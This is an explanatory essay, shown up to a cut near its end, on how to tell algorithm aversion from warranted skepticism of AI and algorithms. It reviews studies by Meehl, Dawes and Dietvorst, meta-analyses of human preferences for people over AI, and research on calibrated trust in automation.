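# How to Tell Algorithm Aversion from Warranted Skepticism of AI

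## What "algorithm aversion" means and when distrust would be a mistake

Algorithm aversion is a term from psychology for the preference people sometimes show for a human forecaster or decision-maker over an algorithm that performs better. The algorithm can be anything from a formula that adds up three test scores to a machine-learning system that reads medical scans. Researchers have reported the aversion among doctors, investors, drivers and the general public, and they usually treat it as an error. Some of the people they describe were making one, but the term has also been applied to people who had good grounds for doubting the algorithm or wanted something it could not give them.

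The idea that refusing an algorithm is an error goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared statistical formulas with experts at predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. The formulas did better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, extended the result to crude formulas whose weights had not been fitted to the outcome. Grove and colleagues (2000) then pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behavior and found algorithms about 10% more accurate on average.

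In one of Dawes's examples, faculty in the University of Oregon's psychology department rated how well the graduate students they had admitted turned out. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with those later ratings (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one), though Dawes could use the committee's ratings for only 23 students. A formula fitted to test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college correlated 0.38. Putting those three measures on a common scale and adding them with equal weights raised the correlation to 0.48. None of these methods predicted well. Dawes explains their ranking by arguing that people know what to look for but are bad at combining it. In a study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. The severity ratings had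 almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

Dawes knew of no study in which experts beat a formula "when both are based on the same codable input variables". That condition doesn't hold when a doctor notices that her patient is slurring his words and the formula has only his lab results. The formula's advantage also varies by field. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that diagnostic formulas rarely beat clinicians' judgment, and that there was generally a trade-off between missing fewer diagnoses and raising fewer false alarms. So the evidence supports presuming that the formula is better when the job is to predict from recorded data, but we still need to check whether a particular tool beats a particular person.

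### What counts as aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), and they wrote in the subtitle that people "erroneously" avoid algorithms after seeing them err. They give the example of a commuter who leaves her usual route on a hunch and gets to work 20 minutes late. She shrugs off the mistake, but they suggest she might well have stopped using her GPS if it had made the same one. In their experiments, the algorithm forecast better than the human, so anyone who bet on the human was making the worse bet.

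*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) tabulates two dozen definitions from the literature and adopts an even stricter one, which requires the person to know the algorithm is better. Participants chose whether an algorithm with a 70% chance of success or a human expert with a 60% chance should carry out a service, and earned €4 if the service succeeded. Choosing the human cut the expected payment from €2.80 to €2.40. Participants had to pass test questions first, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain that choice, and this is about as clear a case of mistaken distrust as there is.

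Outside the laboratory, people rarely have numbers comparing human and algorithmic performance. In the law review article *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) accept a "softer" sense of the term, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence about who performs better. They write that this preference might or might not be a mistake. They also allow for a sense in which the human really is better, and they think people appear to be right in those cases. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, measured something close to the soft version. They gave nationally representative samples in six countries ten decisions, mostly involving serious risks, and a strong majority wanted a human to decide. Some respondents had no information about either option, so choosing the human was not a demonstrable error on their part. The preference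 may be less general than it looks, since Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *In Praise of Computation*, found people about evenly split across a different set of choices.

The loosest usage counts any preference for humans over algorithms. In *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?* (2020), Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl defined aversion as a "biased assessment". In *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making* (2024), they said the field had no shared understanding of the term and defined it as a preference for humans over algorithms, without mentioning bias. Qin and colleagues, in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), also use "AI aversion" for any preference for people over AI. Pooling 163 studies, they found such a preference, of about half a standard deviation, wherever people saw the AI as no more capable than a human or thought the task called for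 a personal touch. MIT Sloan's summary of the study, *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, gives the example of running an experiment with human participants, a job at which AI had not yet proved itself competent. Under this definition, someone who prefers a human for that job because the human is better at it shows "AI aversion".

Algorithm aversion is by definition a mistake only in the strict sense, and problems start when researchers measure it in a looser sense but still call it a mistake. The Japanese scholar Sugitani (杉谷, 2026), introducing beginners to AI in personnel evaluation, defines aversion as disliking AI even when one knows it outperforms people. Her example is a buyer who loves a painting, learns that an AI made it, and no longer thinks it worth the price. But the buyer isn't making a forecast that could be wrong, and perhaps he wanted to pay partly for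 the work of a human painter. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) noticed a related problem in how other researchers cite the 2015 paper, which they treat as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it was about the effect of seeing one err.

Logg and her co-authors also introduced the opposite term, algorithm appreciation, which means giving advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm rather than a person. For example, a picnicker might ignore a neighbor's warning of rain but pack up when a weather app gives the same warning. Appreciation can be sensible. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a driver follows a navigation app past a "road closed" sign. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) links this over-reliance, in which people defer to an algorithm even when they know better, to appreciation that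 has become unreflective.

Trust also differs from reliance. Trust is a person's belief or attitude about whether a system will serve them well, and reliance is what they do with its advice, in particular how often they follow it when it differs from their own judgment. A commuter can trust her navigation app completely and still take a slower road because she likes the view. An office worker can think the scheduling software is terrible and still follow it every day because his manager checks.

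### Why people refuse

The commuter's choice would look like aversion to anyone who only counted how often she followed the app, so the reason for a refusal matters. Sunstein and Gaffe collect twelve mechanisms from the literature and group them by whether they arise from the person's own needs, a general attitude to technology, or the task. For deciding whether a refusal is a mistake, it is more useful to group them by whether the person is responding to a belief about accuracy, a goal other than accuracy, or an incentive such as reputation or legal liability. The right-hand column below uses this second grouping.

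| Mechanism in Sunstein and Gaffe | Example | Kind of reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgiving humans more readily | Going back to a doctor after a misdiagnosis, but dropping an app after one bad tip | Belief |
| Lack of understanding | Doubting that software can pick jokes for you better than your friends can | Belief |
| Confidence in a human expert | Trusting a licensed doctor's diagnosis over a program's | Belief |
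| Neglected factors | IT staff who foresee damage elsewhere in the company's systems | Belief |
| Confirmation and status quo bias | A ride-share driver who sticks to familiar pick-up spots | Belief |
| Loss and risk aversion | A bond trader who rejects a forecast of losses | Belief, sometimes incentive |
| Unique skills | A cardiologist with twenty years' practice | Belief, sometimes incentive |
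| Discomfort with new technology | An investor who avoids automated advice | Belief or goal |
| Unsuitable task | Naming a child | Belief or goal |
| Moral or emotional qualms | Wanting a person to decide on bail | Goal, sometimes belief |
| Agency and control | Planning your own vacation | Goal |
| Herding and conformity | A driver who stays near colleagues so as not to look silly | Incentive or belief |

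Several rows resist sorting, because one refusal can have more than one motive. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, has an economic model that helps with part of this. An evaluator looks at a piece of work, knows whether a human or an algorithm produced it, and approves it if

E[*q* | *s*, *g*] ≥ *c*<sub>g</sub>

Here *q* is the true quality of the work, *s* is an imperfect signal of that quality, *g* is the source (human or algorithm), and *c*<sub>g</sub> is the evaluator's distaste for work from that source. The left side, expected quality, mixes two things: what the evaluator already believed about the average ability of that source, and the signal in front of her. The more precise the signal, the less her prior belief counts. So an evaluator can reject an algorithm's work because she expects algorithms to be worse, or because her *c* for algorithms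 is higher than her *c* for humans, and a single rejection looks the same either way. Better information about quality should separate them, since it shrinks the effect of the belief and leaves the distaste where it was. (Antoniou's own experiment, in which participants marked answers to economics questions as correct or incorrect, found no preference for human answers, so there was nothing to separate.)

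An incentive to reject the algorithm's advice would enter this formula in the same place as a dislike of algorithms, as a penalty for accepting the advice. Someone who fears blame and someone who simply dislikes machines can therefore behave identically, even after both have seen the accuracy figures.

Beliefs about accuracy are the easiest of these to criticize because they can be factually wrong. The joke recommender in the table predicts what people will find funny better than their friends and family do, and people become more willing to use it once they learn how it works. The IT staff, however, may have been right about the damage. Even a false belief isn't necessarily a bias. Sunstein and Gaffe accept that the cardiologist might believe "reasonably even if wrongly" that she will outdo the algorithm. To call her biased, one would also need to show, for instance, that she had seen good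 evidence and discounted it, or that doctors like her consistently err in the same direction.

Accuracy figures can't refute a goal the way they can refute a belief. Dawes tells of overhearing a young woman at a fair complain that a psychology department had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview. "How can they possibly tell what I'm like?" she asked. She believed an interview would have revealed more, and Dawes has evidence against that. But she also seems to have wanted a hearing, and to answer that he has to make a moral argument instead. He replies that fair treatment matters more than face-to-face treatment, and that selecting people by a worse method is "cheating the people we serve". I think this argument is fairly strong when a bad prediction harms somebody else.

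The case for calling distrust a mistake is much weaker when someone is planning her own vacation. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) treats letting an algorithm decide as trading control for a better outcome. On that view, someone who declines may just value control more. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest telling such people how much money or health they lose by deciding for themselves, which is reasonable, but some will still decline. *Just Because We Can, Doesn't Mean We Should* (Hannon, Ciriello and Gal, 2024) goes further and presents algorithm aversion as a "principled resistance".

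When incentives discourage using an algorithm, a person may be acting sensibly by refusing it, even if the refusal is a bad thing. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another human. A doctor who knows this has a reason to avoid an algorithm, however accurate she thinks it is. Incentives can also encourage people to use algorithms. Sunstein and Gaffe describe a junior employee who follows the algorithm because creative analysis carries more career risk. Both people are responding to incentives, so it would be a mistake to call either of them biased. If the doctor's patients lose out, the criticism should be directed at whoever set up the penalties. More data on accuracy will do little to change her behavior unless it changes what others blame her for.

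### Four questions to ask of any refusal

Sunstein and Gaffe discuss a study of ride-share drivers in which an algorithm recommended where to go to find passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow the advice when it clashed with their past experience, or when it would have sent them away from where other drivers had gathered. Whether that is algorithm aversion depends on the answers to four questions, which apply equally well to a patient, a judge or a chatbot user.

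A driver shows algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if he knows that the recommendations beat his own habits. Sunstein and Gaffe say it is unclear how the algorithm was explained to the drivers. If a driver had only his own record of good and bad corners to go on, his evidence warranted doubt, whether or not the algorithm later proved right.

The designers built the algorithm to make the best use of all the drivers together, while each driver presumably wanted fares for himself. Sunstein and Gaffe concede that this weakens the case for aversion, but they still infer that aversion played some part. They reason that better use of all the drivers raises their total income, so many and perhaps most of them would have gained by complying. That inference seems too quick to me, because the total could rise even if the very drivers who ignored the advice would have earned less by following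 it.

Whether an algorithm is better depends on whom it is compared with. It can outperform the average driver's guess but do worse than a veteran who knows the neighborhood. Similarly, Sunstein and Gaffe report that algorithms outperform 90% of judges in bail decisions, while the remaining 10% outperform the algorithms. Whether it is a mistake to prefer the judge depends on which judge is available and whether anyone can tell in advance which judges are in the top tenth.

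In their experiment, Filiz and colleagues could count every choice of a human expert as algorithm aversion because they had fixed the payoff, set the odds, and told everyone the odds. At work, the person judging whether someone is averse often has a stake in the matter. MIT Sloan's summary describes a recruiter who sees résumé screening as an impersonal task that AI does better, and an applicant who objects to the same screening because a job application is very personal to her. If the recruiter calls her averse, he is assuming that the screening only has to be good for his purposes.

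## The experiments that named algorithm aversion, and later tests

Dietvorst and colleagues also paid people for accuracy in their 2015 experiments. In the first of five studies, 361 people in a laboratory at the Wharton School played an MBA admissions officer. They read real applicants' test scores, interview ratings, work experience and other details, and forecast each applicant's percentile in the class on a measure of success. The measure combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises two years later. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. The instructions described it as sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts".

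The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 90. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw its error after each one. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the model's errors. A third did both, so its members could compare themselves with the model applicant by applicant, and a control group did neither. Everyone then made a binding choice to be paid for either their own or the model's next ten forecasts, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

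People who had watched the model were much less likely to bet on it than those who had not. On the paid forecasts, the model was off by 22.1 percentiles on average and the participants by 26.6, so the model's forecasts were worth $1.78 and their own $1.38. Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who had only watched the model. Practice did not significantly lower people's confidence in their own forecasts.

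Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model win the practice round, but the share was lower in this first study. The sample sizes in the paper's statistical tests imply that 61 of the 90 saw the model win, so about a third had some evidence, though from only 15 applicants, for choosing their own forecasts. Even the 61 who saw the model win were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

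### How good was the model?

The paper compares the model with people, but not with a forecaster who ignores the applications. If percentiles are evenly spread between 0 and 100, someone who always answers 50 will be off by 0 to 50 points, and by 25 on average. The model's error of 22.1 was only about 12% smaller than that. The participants' error of 26.6 was about 6% larger, so they would have been more accurate on average if they had answered 50 for all ten forecasts.

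The model looks better under the rule that set the bonuses. A constant guess of 50 lands within five percentiles about one time in ten, which earns about $1, so both the model and the participants beat it. The rule pays nothing for a miss of 6 or a miss of 60, so wild guesses raise the average error without lowering the bonus any more than a near miss would. The model's forecasts also correlated 0.53 with the students' real results, against 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. The model could partly predict who would succeed, but it still missed most students by a lot.

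Participants initially expected too much of the model. The control group guessed that it would come within five percentiles 47% of the time. The true figure was about 18%, based on the model's earnings of $1.78 out of a possible $10. People who had watched the model guessed 28%, and people who had watched both forecasters guessed 37%. Even these participants overestimated the model, so their loss of confidence is hard to see as a bias. They had heard that the model was sophisticated and then seen it miss by more than 20 percentiles at a time.

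Choosing their own forecasts over the model's was still a mistake for participants who wanted the money. It cost them 40 cents on average, because the model, though weak, was more accurate than they were. Much of the problem was overconfidence. Those who had watched only the model had never seen one of their own forecasts scored. They expected to come within five percentiles 33% of the time, but participants actually did so about 14% of the time. Choosing their own forecasts was reasonable given that expectation.

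That explanation doesn't work for the people who had seen both, whose average estimates were 37% for the model and 32% for themselves. They gave these estimates after making the paid forecasts, so they may have thought differently when they chose. But Dietvorst and colleagues found the same gap between belief and choice across their studies, where most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. In the later studies, participants also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That is a reasonable belief about a fixed formula, but it didn't justify betting on the human here, because people got no feedback during the paid forecasts.

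### A better model, and less aversion

Two of the five studies tested whether people would stick with a model that was clearly good. The task was easier: ranking U.S. states from 1 to 50 by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants saw each state's population rank, its number of major airports and a few other facts. They practiced on ten states, then chose whether to use their own forecast or the model's for a single paid round. An exact answer earned $1, and each rank of error took off 15 cents.

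The table compares the first study with the larger of the two airline studies. The figures for a constant guess are calculated from the payment rules, assuming evenly spread percentiles for the MBA students.

| | MBA students | Airline passengers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's average error | 22.1 percentiles | 4.3 ranks |
| Participants' average error | 26.6 percentiles | 8.3 ranks |
| Average error of always guessing the middle | 25 percentiles | 12.5 ranks |
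| Bonus from the model | $1.78 for ten forecasts | $0.49 for one forecast |
| Bonus from participants' own forecasts | $1.38 | $0.30 |
| Bonus from always guessing the middle | About $1.00 | About $0.13 |

The airline model made about half as much error as people did and about a third as much as a constant guess. People who had seen it perform were still less likely to choose it than people who had not. This result is the best reply to the objection that the original model was too weak to deserve trust.

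However, the evidence for this reply is weaker than the evidence from the MBA task. In the first airline study, with 410 people, participants who saw both forecasters chose the model significantly less often than those who had not seen it perform (p = .030). When the first group was limited to those who saw the model do better, the difference was no longer significant (p = .111). Dietvorst and colleagues then repeated the study with 1,036 people, partly because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. The effect held among those who saw the model do better (p = .002), but it was not large. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

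Watching the airline model gave people a more accurate idea of how often it was exactly right, but a less accurate idea of its average error. Control participants in the larger study expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right. It got 6, and people who had watched it guessed about 15. The model's average error was about 4.4 ranks. The control group guessed 5.1, while people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own guessed 6.5. That second group estimated their own average error almost exactly, at 8.3 ranks. So on average they thought the model was better than they were, but underestimated the gap. Anyone who thought the model was better and still bet on themselves was making a mistake, unless they cared about something besides the bonus.

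The last of the five studies returned to the MBA task and had people choose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Here too, seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation either. Still, people seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own.

### Control and the hope of a perfect forecast

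Some participants may have wanted a say in the forecast. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict high school students' percentiles on a math test, and told them in advance that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between the model's unaltered forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model's. When they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose to use them, and when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, 73% did.

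A later study in the same paper shrank the permitted change. With no change allowed, 47% chose the model. With changes of up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the figures were 71%, 71% and 68%. A change of 2 percentiles can do almost nothing for a model that misses by 17.5, so people who accepted the model on those terms but would have refused it otherwise can't have been objecting mainly to its accuracy. They seem to have wanted some control, though they didn't use all of it. Those allowed 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.3 on average, and those allowed 10 moved them by 5. (The menu may have helped a little, since the fixed option began "Use only the statistical model's" estimates and the adjustable ones dropped the "only".)

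Letting people adjust the model's forecasts usually raised accuracy as well, because more people used the model and most of them stayed close to it. The kind of limit on adjustments matters, though. In a version with the airline task, 77% accepted the model when they could overrule half its forecasts by any amount, compared with 47% when they could change nothing. Yet the two groups forecast about equally badly, partly because some people who could overrule the model changed its forecasts by a lot. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, a replication on two online platforms, only partly confirmed the benefit of letting people adjust forecasts and reported problems in reproducing the earlier results.

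Another possible motive is the hope of getting a forecast exactly right. In research from 2020 that Chicago Booth describes, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found that people have "diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error". An error of 2 instead of 0 bothers them more than an error of 12 instead of 10.

Suppose one forecaster always misses by 9, and another is perfect half the time and misses by 20 the other half. The second has a larger average error, 10 rather than 9. But if how bad a miss feels grows with the square root of its size, the steady forecaster's misses average 3 on that scale and the erratic one's about 2.2, so the erratic one seems better. People who feel this way will tend to prefer a human who might be exactly right to an algorithm that is always slightly off.

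Whether that preference is a mistake depends on what the forecast is for. A diver looking for a wreck with a short-range detector gains nothing from missing by 200 meters instead of 400, so she should choose the forecaster most likely to be exactly right. A manager ordering stock pays for every unsold item, so he should want the smallest average error. In one of Dietvorst and Bharti's experiments, people paid extra for a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast even though it didn't raise their expected earnings, which was a waste if they only wanted money.

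Dietvorst and Bharti also varied how unpredictable the outcomes were. The algorithm always used the best available strategy, but it made fewer perfect forecasts when outcomes were less predictable. People then chose their own forecasts more often, even when they knew that the algorithm did better on average. According to Chicago Booth, they thought they were more likely than the algorithm to be perfect. That belief is easier to criticize than the preference for perfect forecasts, since the uncertainty lowered their own chances too. It also can't explain the 2015 results, because participants in the airline studies thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast.

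### Repeated use and the usual method

The 2015 participants made a single choice that covered all their paid forecasts, ten in the MBA task and one in the airline task. People with diabetes who get dosing advice from an algorithm can instead decide each time whether to follow it. In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin looked for the same asymmetry in 221,000 insulin-dosing decisions and found the opposite. Patients reduced their use of the algorithm after it made a mistake, but by less than they increased it after making a mistake themselves.

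Lin then ran a laboratory experiment in which people's reactions to mistakes favored the human when they made a single decision, as in the 2015 experiments, but favored the algorithm when they decided repeatedly. One plausible reason is that someone who can change her mind next time doesn't have to settle which forecaster is better, and can count her own bad doses against herself as they accumulate. The patients may also have been unusually open to algorithms, since they were already using one. Still, they made many decisions with real consequences, and their behavior makes it hard to treat the 2015 asymmetry as a general fact about how people react to machines' errors.

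Another limitation of the 2015 experiments is that the model and the humans made different mistakes. To see how people judge identical mistakes, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told 594 people about a college that tested either its human admissions officer or an admissions algorithm on old applications. Thirty of the applicants had failed to graduate, and the officer or algorithm missed 16 of them. The researchers also varied which method was the usual one. They said that the college had used the usual method for ten years, that it was common elsewhere, and that the admissions system depended on it.

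When humans were the usual method, 55% of participants who read about the officer's errors still recommended human officers for the future. Only 11% of those who read about the same errors by the algorithm recommended algorithms. The gap disappeared when the algorithm was the usual method, with 18% recommending humans and 19% recommending algorithms. In a second scenario, about inspecting loudspeakers for defects, making the algorithm the usual method reversed the preference. There, 31% recommended the algorithm after reading about its errors, and 7% recommended the human after reading about the same errors.

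A good part of what looks like hostility to algorithms may be a preference for whatever method is already in place. That preference can be reasonable, since participants saw test results for only one of the two methods and had to guess how the other would have done. If a college has relied on its admissions officers for a decade and most other colleges do the same, that is some evidence that the officers do the job well, and replacing them has costs. Tariq and colleagues make a similar argument, but they didn't test how much of the effect comes from such inferences, and all the choices were hypothetical.

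People still judged the algorithm's errors somewhat more harshly than the human's, even when the algorithm was the usual method. On a six-point scale of how serious and worrying the admissions errors were, the algorithm scored 0.31 points worse than the human in that case, compared with 0.78 points worse when humans were the usual method. People's inferences about which method works better explain why they would recommend one of them, but explain less well why missing the same 16 students should be a more serious mistake when a computer does it.

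### Algorithm appreciation

People often start out favoring the algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, showed 202 people a photograph of a man and asked them to guess his weight. Everyone then got the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply took the average. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

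weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds and moves to 153 after seeing the advice of 163 has moved halfway, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it came from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it came from other people. The man weighed 164 pounds, so moving further toward the advice made their guesses more accurate.

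Logg and colleagues also found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people when they forecast song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). They asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment, to predict the result of the dating experiment. The researchers could win a $100 bonus for accuracy, but on average they wrongly predicted that people would give more weight to human advice.

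These findings are compatible with the 2015 experiments, where people who had not yet seen the model perform either preferred it or were about evenly split. Logg and colleagues reran the control condition of the airline task, but had some people choose between the model and another participant instead of between the model and themselves. People chose the model over another participant 88% of the time and over themselves 66% of the time. The difference fits the MBA results, where people overrated their own forecasts.

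A preference for algorithms isn't automatically correct. In the photograph experiment, the advice was the same number produced in the same way under both labels, so there was no good reason to trust one label more, although participants couldn't know that. People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still use it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice from the guesses of 314 people. The best policy is to average one's own estimate with the single person's, a weight of 0.5, and to adopt the algorithm's answer almost entirely, a weight near 1. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but also underweighted it by more.

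In one study, 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public forecast world events. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, they ended up less accurate than the public. But this result rests on three forecasts. In one of them, the advice gave a 12% chance that sanctions would be imposed over a cyberattack before a deadline. The sanctions were imposed in time, so professionals who ignored that advice lost no accuracy by doing so.

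### Whether the meta-analyses measure mistakes

Individual results point both ways. Two large meta-analyses published in 2025 both concluded that the average response leans against AI, but neither average shows how often people are making a mistake.

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues split the tasks at the median ratings for how capable AI seemed and how much a personal approach mattered. People preferred AI by 0.20 standard deviations where AI seemed capable and a personal approach was unimportant. They preferred humans by 0.36 where AI seemed capable but a personal approach was important, and by 0.70 where AI seemed less capable and a personal approach was unimportant. In announcing the results, MIT Sloan (2025) wrote that people often prefer human decisions "even when AI performs better".

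The analysis can't establish that as a general finding. According to MIT Sloan's longer summary, the capability scores came from coders who rated how capable they perceived AI to be in each setting, not from measurements of whether the particular system beat the particular human. *AI aversion or appreciation?* also pools studies well beyond forecasting, including experiments on the credibility of machine-written news, robots in restaurants and machines making moral decisions. Accuracy figures can't show that a diner is wrong to prefer a waiter to a robot. The preference for humans was strongest where the coders thought AI was relatively weak, which is where preferring a human is most likely to be right.

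Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 comparisons involving 76,142 people and found an average effect of −0.21, or about a fifth of a standard deviation against AI. But according to their statistical output, *Descriptive Statistics*, the true effect in a new comparison would probably fall between −1.20 and 0.78, a range that runs from strong aversion to strong appreciation.

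The same output also breaks the comparisons down by how the AI performed relative to the human:

| AI's performance relative to the human | Number of comparisons | Average effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worse | 28 | −0.53 |
| Equal | 102 | −0.23 |
| Better | 35 | −0.11 |
| Not coded | 275 | Not reported |

Algorithm aversion in the strict sense requires an algorithm that performs better, so at most the 35 comparisons in the third row clearly qualify. Their average is not significantly different from zero. With so few comparisons, a modest aversion could easily go undetected, and an average near zero is compatible with some people making serious mistakes. But resistance was strongest where the AI was worse, as one would expect if people were responding sensibly to quality. Where the two performed equally, choosing the human did not reduce accuracy.

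Zehnle and colleagues go further and conclude that resistance to AI is "often an artifact of how researchers study it". They report that the effect shrinks as studies become more realistic. The individual comparisons in *Descriptive Statistics* give this only weak support. Aversion was no smaller in field studies (−0.25) than elsewhere (−0.21). It was somewhat smaller when participants had a real incentive (−0.16 against −0.22) and when researchers measured actual behavior (−0.14 against −0.23), but neither difference was significant. There were also few such comparisons: 21 from the field, 52 with incentives and 67 that measured behavior.

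Other features of the studies made a clearer difference. The effect was −0.38 when the same people judged both AI and humans, and −0.19 when different people judged each. People resisted AI that acted with extensive autonomy (−0.28) but showed almost no resistance to AI with limited autonomy (−0.05), which fits the finding that people accept a model once they can adjust it. The effect was also smaller in studies from 2020 onward (−0.12) than in those from 2015 to 2019 (−0.42), perhaps because AI had improved or because people had grown used to it.

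The average effect also depended on the human alternative to AI. It was −0.27 when the alternative was an expert, as in 355 of the 440 comparisons, and 0.01 when it was a non-expert. Much of the measured resistance to AI therefore comes from people who preferred an expert, often in studies where nobody had coded whether the AI was better.

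## Calibrated trust and the rational benchmark

To show that people rely too little on an algorithm, researchers need some idea of how much people should rely on it. The usual benchmark is calibrated trust, or trust that matches how trustworthy the system is for the task. Someone with calibrated trust follows a good forecasting model, ignores a bad one, and changes her mind when a model gets better or worse. This benchmark is fairer to doubters than a word like "aversion" because it treats too much trust and too little as equally possible mistakes. But researchers can use it to judge whether a particular doubter is wrong only if someone can say how trustworthy the system is, and for which tasks.

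### From misuse and disuse to warranted trust

The idea grew out of research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, in which people rely on it too much, from disuse, in which they neglect it. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without properly considering how well people will perform alongside the machine. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

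They didn't blame disuse on operators alone. False alarms are also a common cause, they wrote, and often happen because whoever set the alarm's sensitivity ignored how rare the problem was. When a fault is very rare, most of even a good detector's alarms will be false, and people will start ignoring them.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, explained both misuse and disuse of automation partly by trust, which they defined as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

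Lee and See used "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, and added two more concepts, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust reflects differences in capability. Someone with poor resolution hardly changes her trust when a system improves a lot. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to particular functions and moments. A driver with highly specific trust might rely on her navigation app for directions but not for arrival times, and rely on it less than usual on the day of a marathon. Resolution and specificity matter because a person can have about the right amount of trust on average and still trust the system at the wrong times.

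A general tendency to distrust machines doesn't guarantee good calibration either. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while the others caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though they say this needs more research.

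They also wrote that people can base their trust in automation on what it does (performance), how it works (process) and why someone built it (purpose). The ride-share drivers who ignored advice on where to find passengers may have thought the algorithm performed well but doubted that its purpose was to help them.

Lee and See used "distrust" only for trust that falls short of what the automation can do, so by their definition distrust is always a mistake. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021) allowed for correct distrust. They defined trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and distrust as warranted if a lack of trustworthiness causes it.

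Suppose a user trusts a program's predictions because its interface looks expensive. Expensive interfaces may well go along with good predictions, since both take money. But if the predictions got worse and the interface stayed the same, her trust wouldn't change. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted, even if the program is excellent. They propose testing for this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

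They also insist that trust is always in a "contract", a particular thing the system is supposed to do, and that researchers should state the contract. Overall accuracy may be the wrong contract. In one of their examples, a model gets only half of a set of yes-or-no questions right, no better than a coin toss. But if an explanation shows which kinds of question it tends to get right, a user can trust it on those.

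This account still leaves out whether the person had good reasons. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, draw on a philosophical distinction between well-grounded trust, which matches the system's real trustworthiness, and justified trust, which rests on good evidence. Someone who reads forged reports that a bad system performs excellently can be justified in trusting it. Likewise, if a hospital's staff read credible but mistaken reports that a good program performs badly, their distrust is justified but poorly calibrated. Jacovi and colleagues would call it unwarranted because the program's quality didn't cause it.

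### The trouble with hindsight

Researchers who study AI advice have usually turned calibrated trust into a rule called "appropriate reliance," which is to follow the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this is a bad standard for judging people's decisions, because people have to decide before anyone knows whether the AI is right.

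*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of someone who sees a weather forecast and takes an umbrella, but then it doesn't rain. Taking the umbrella could still have been a good decision, because even a modest chance of rain justifies it if getting soaked would be much worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing.

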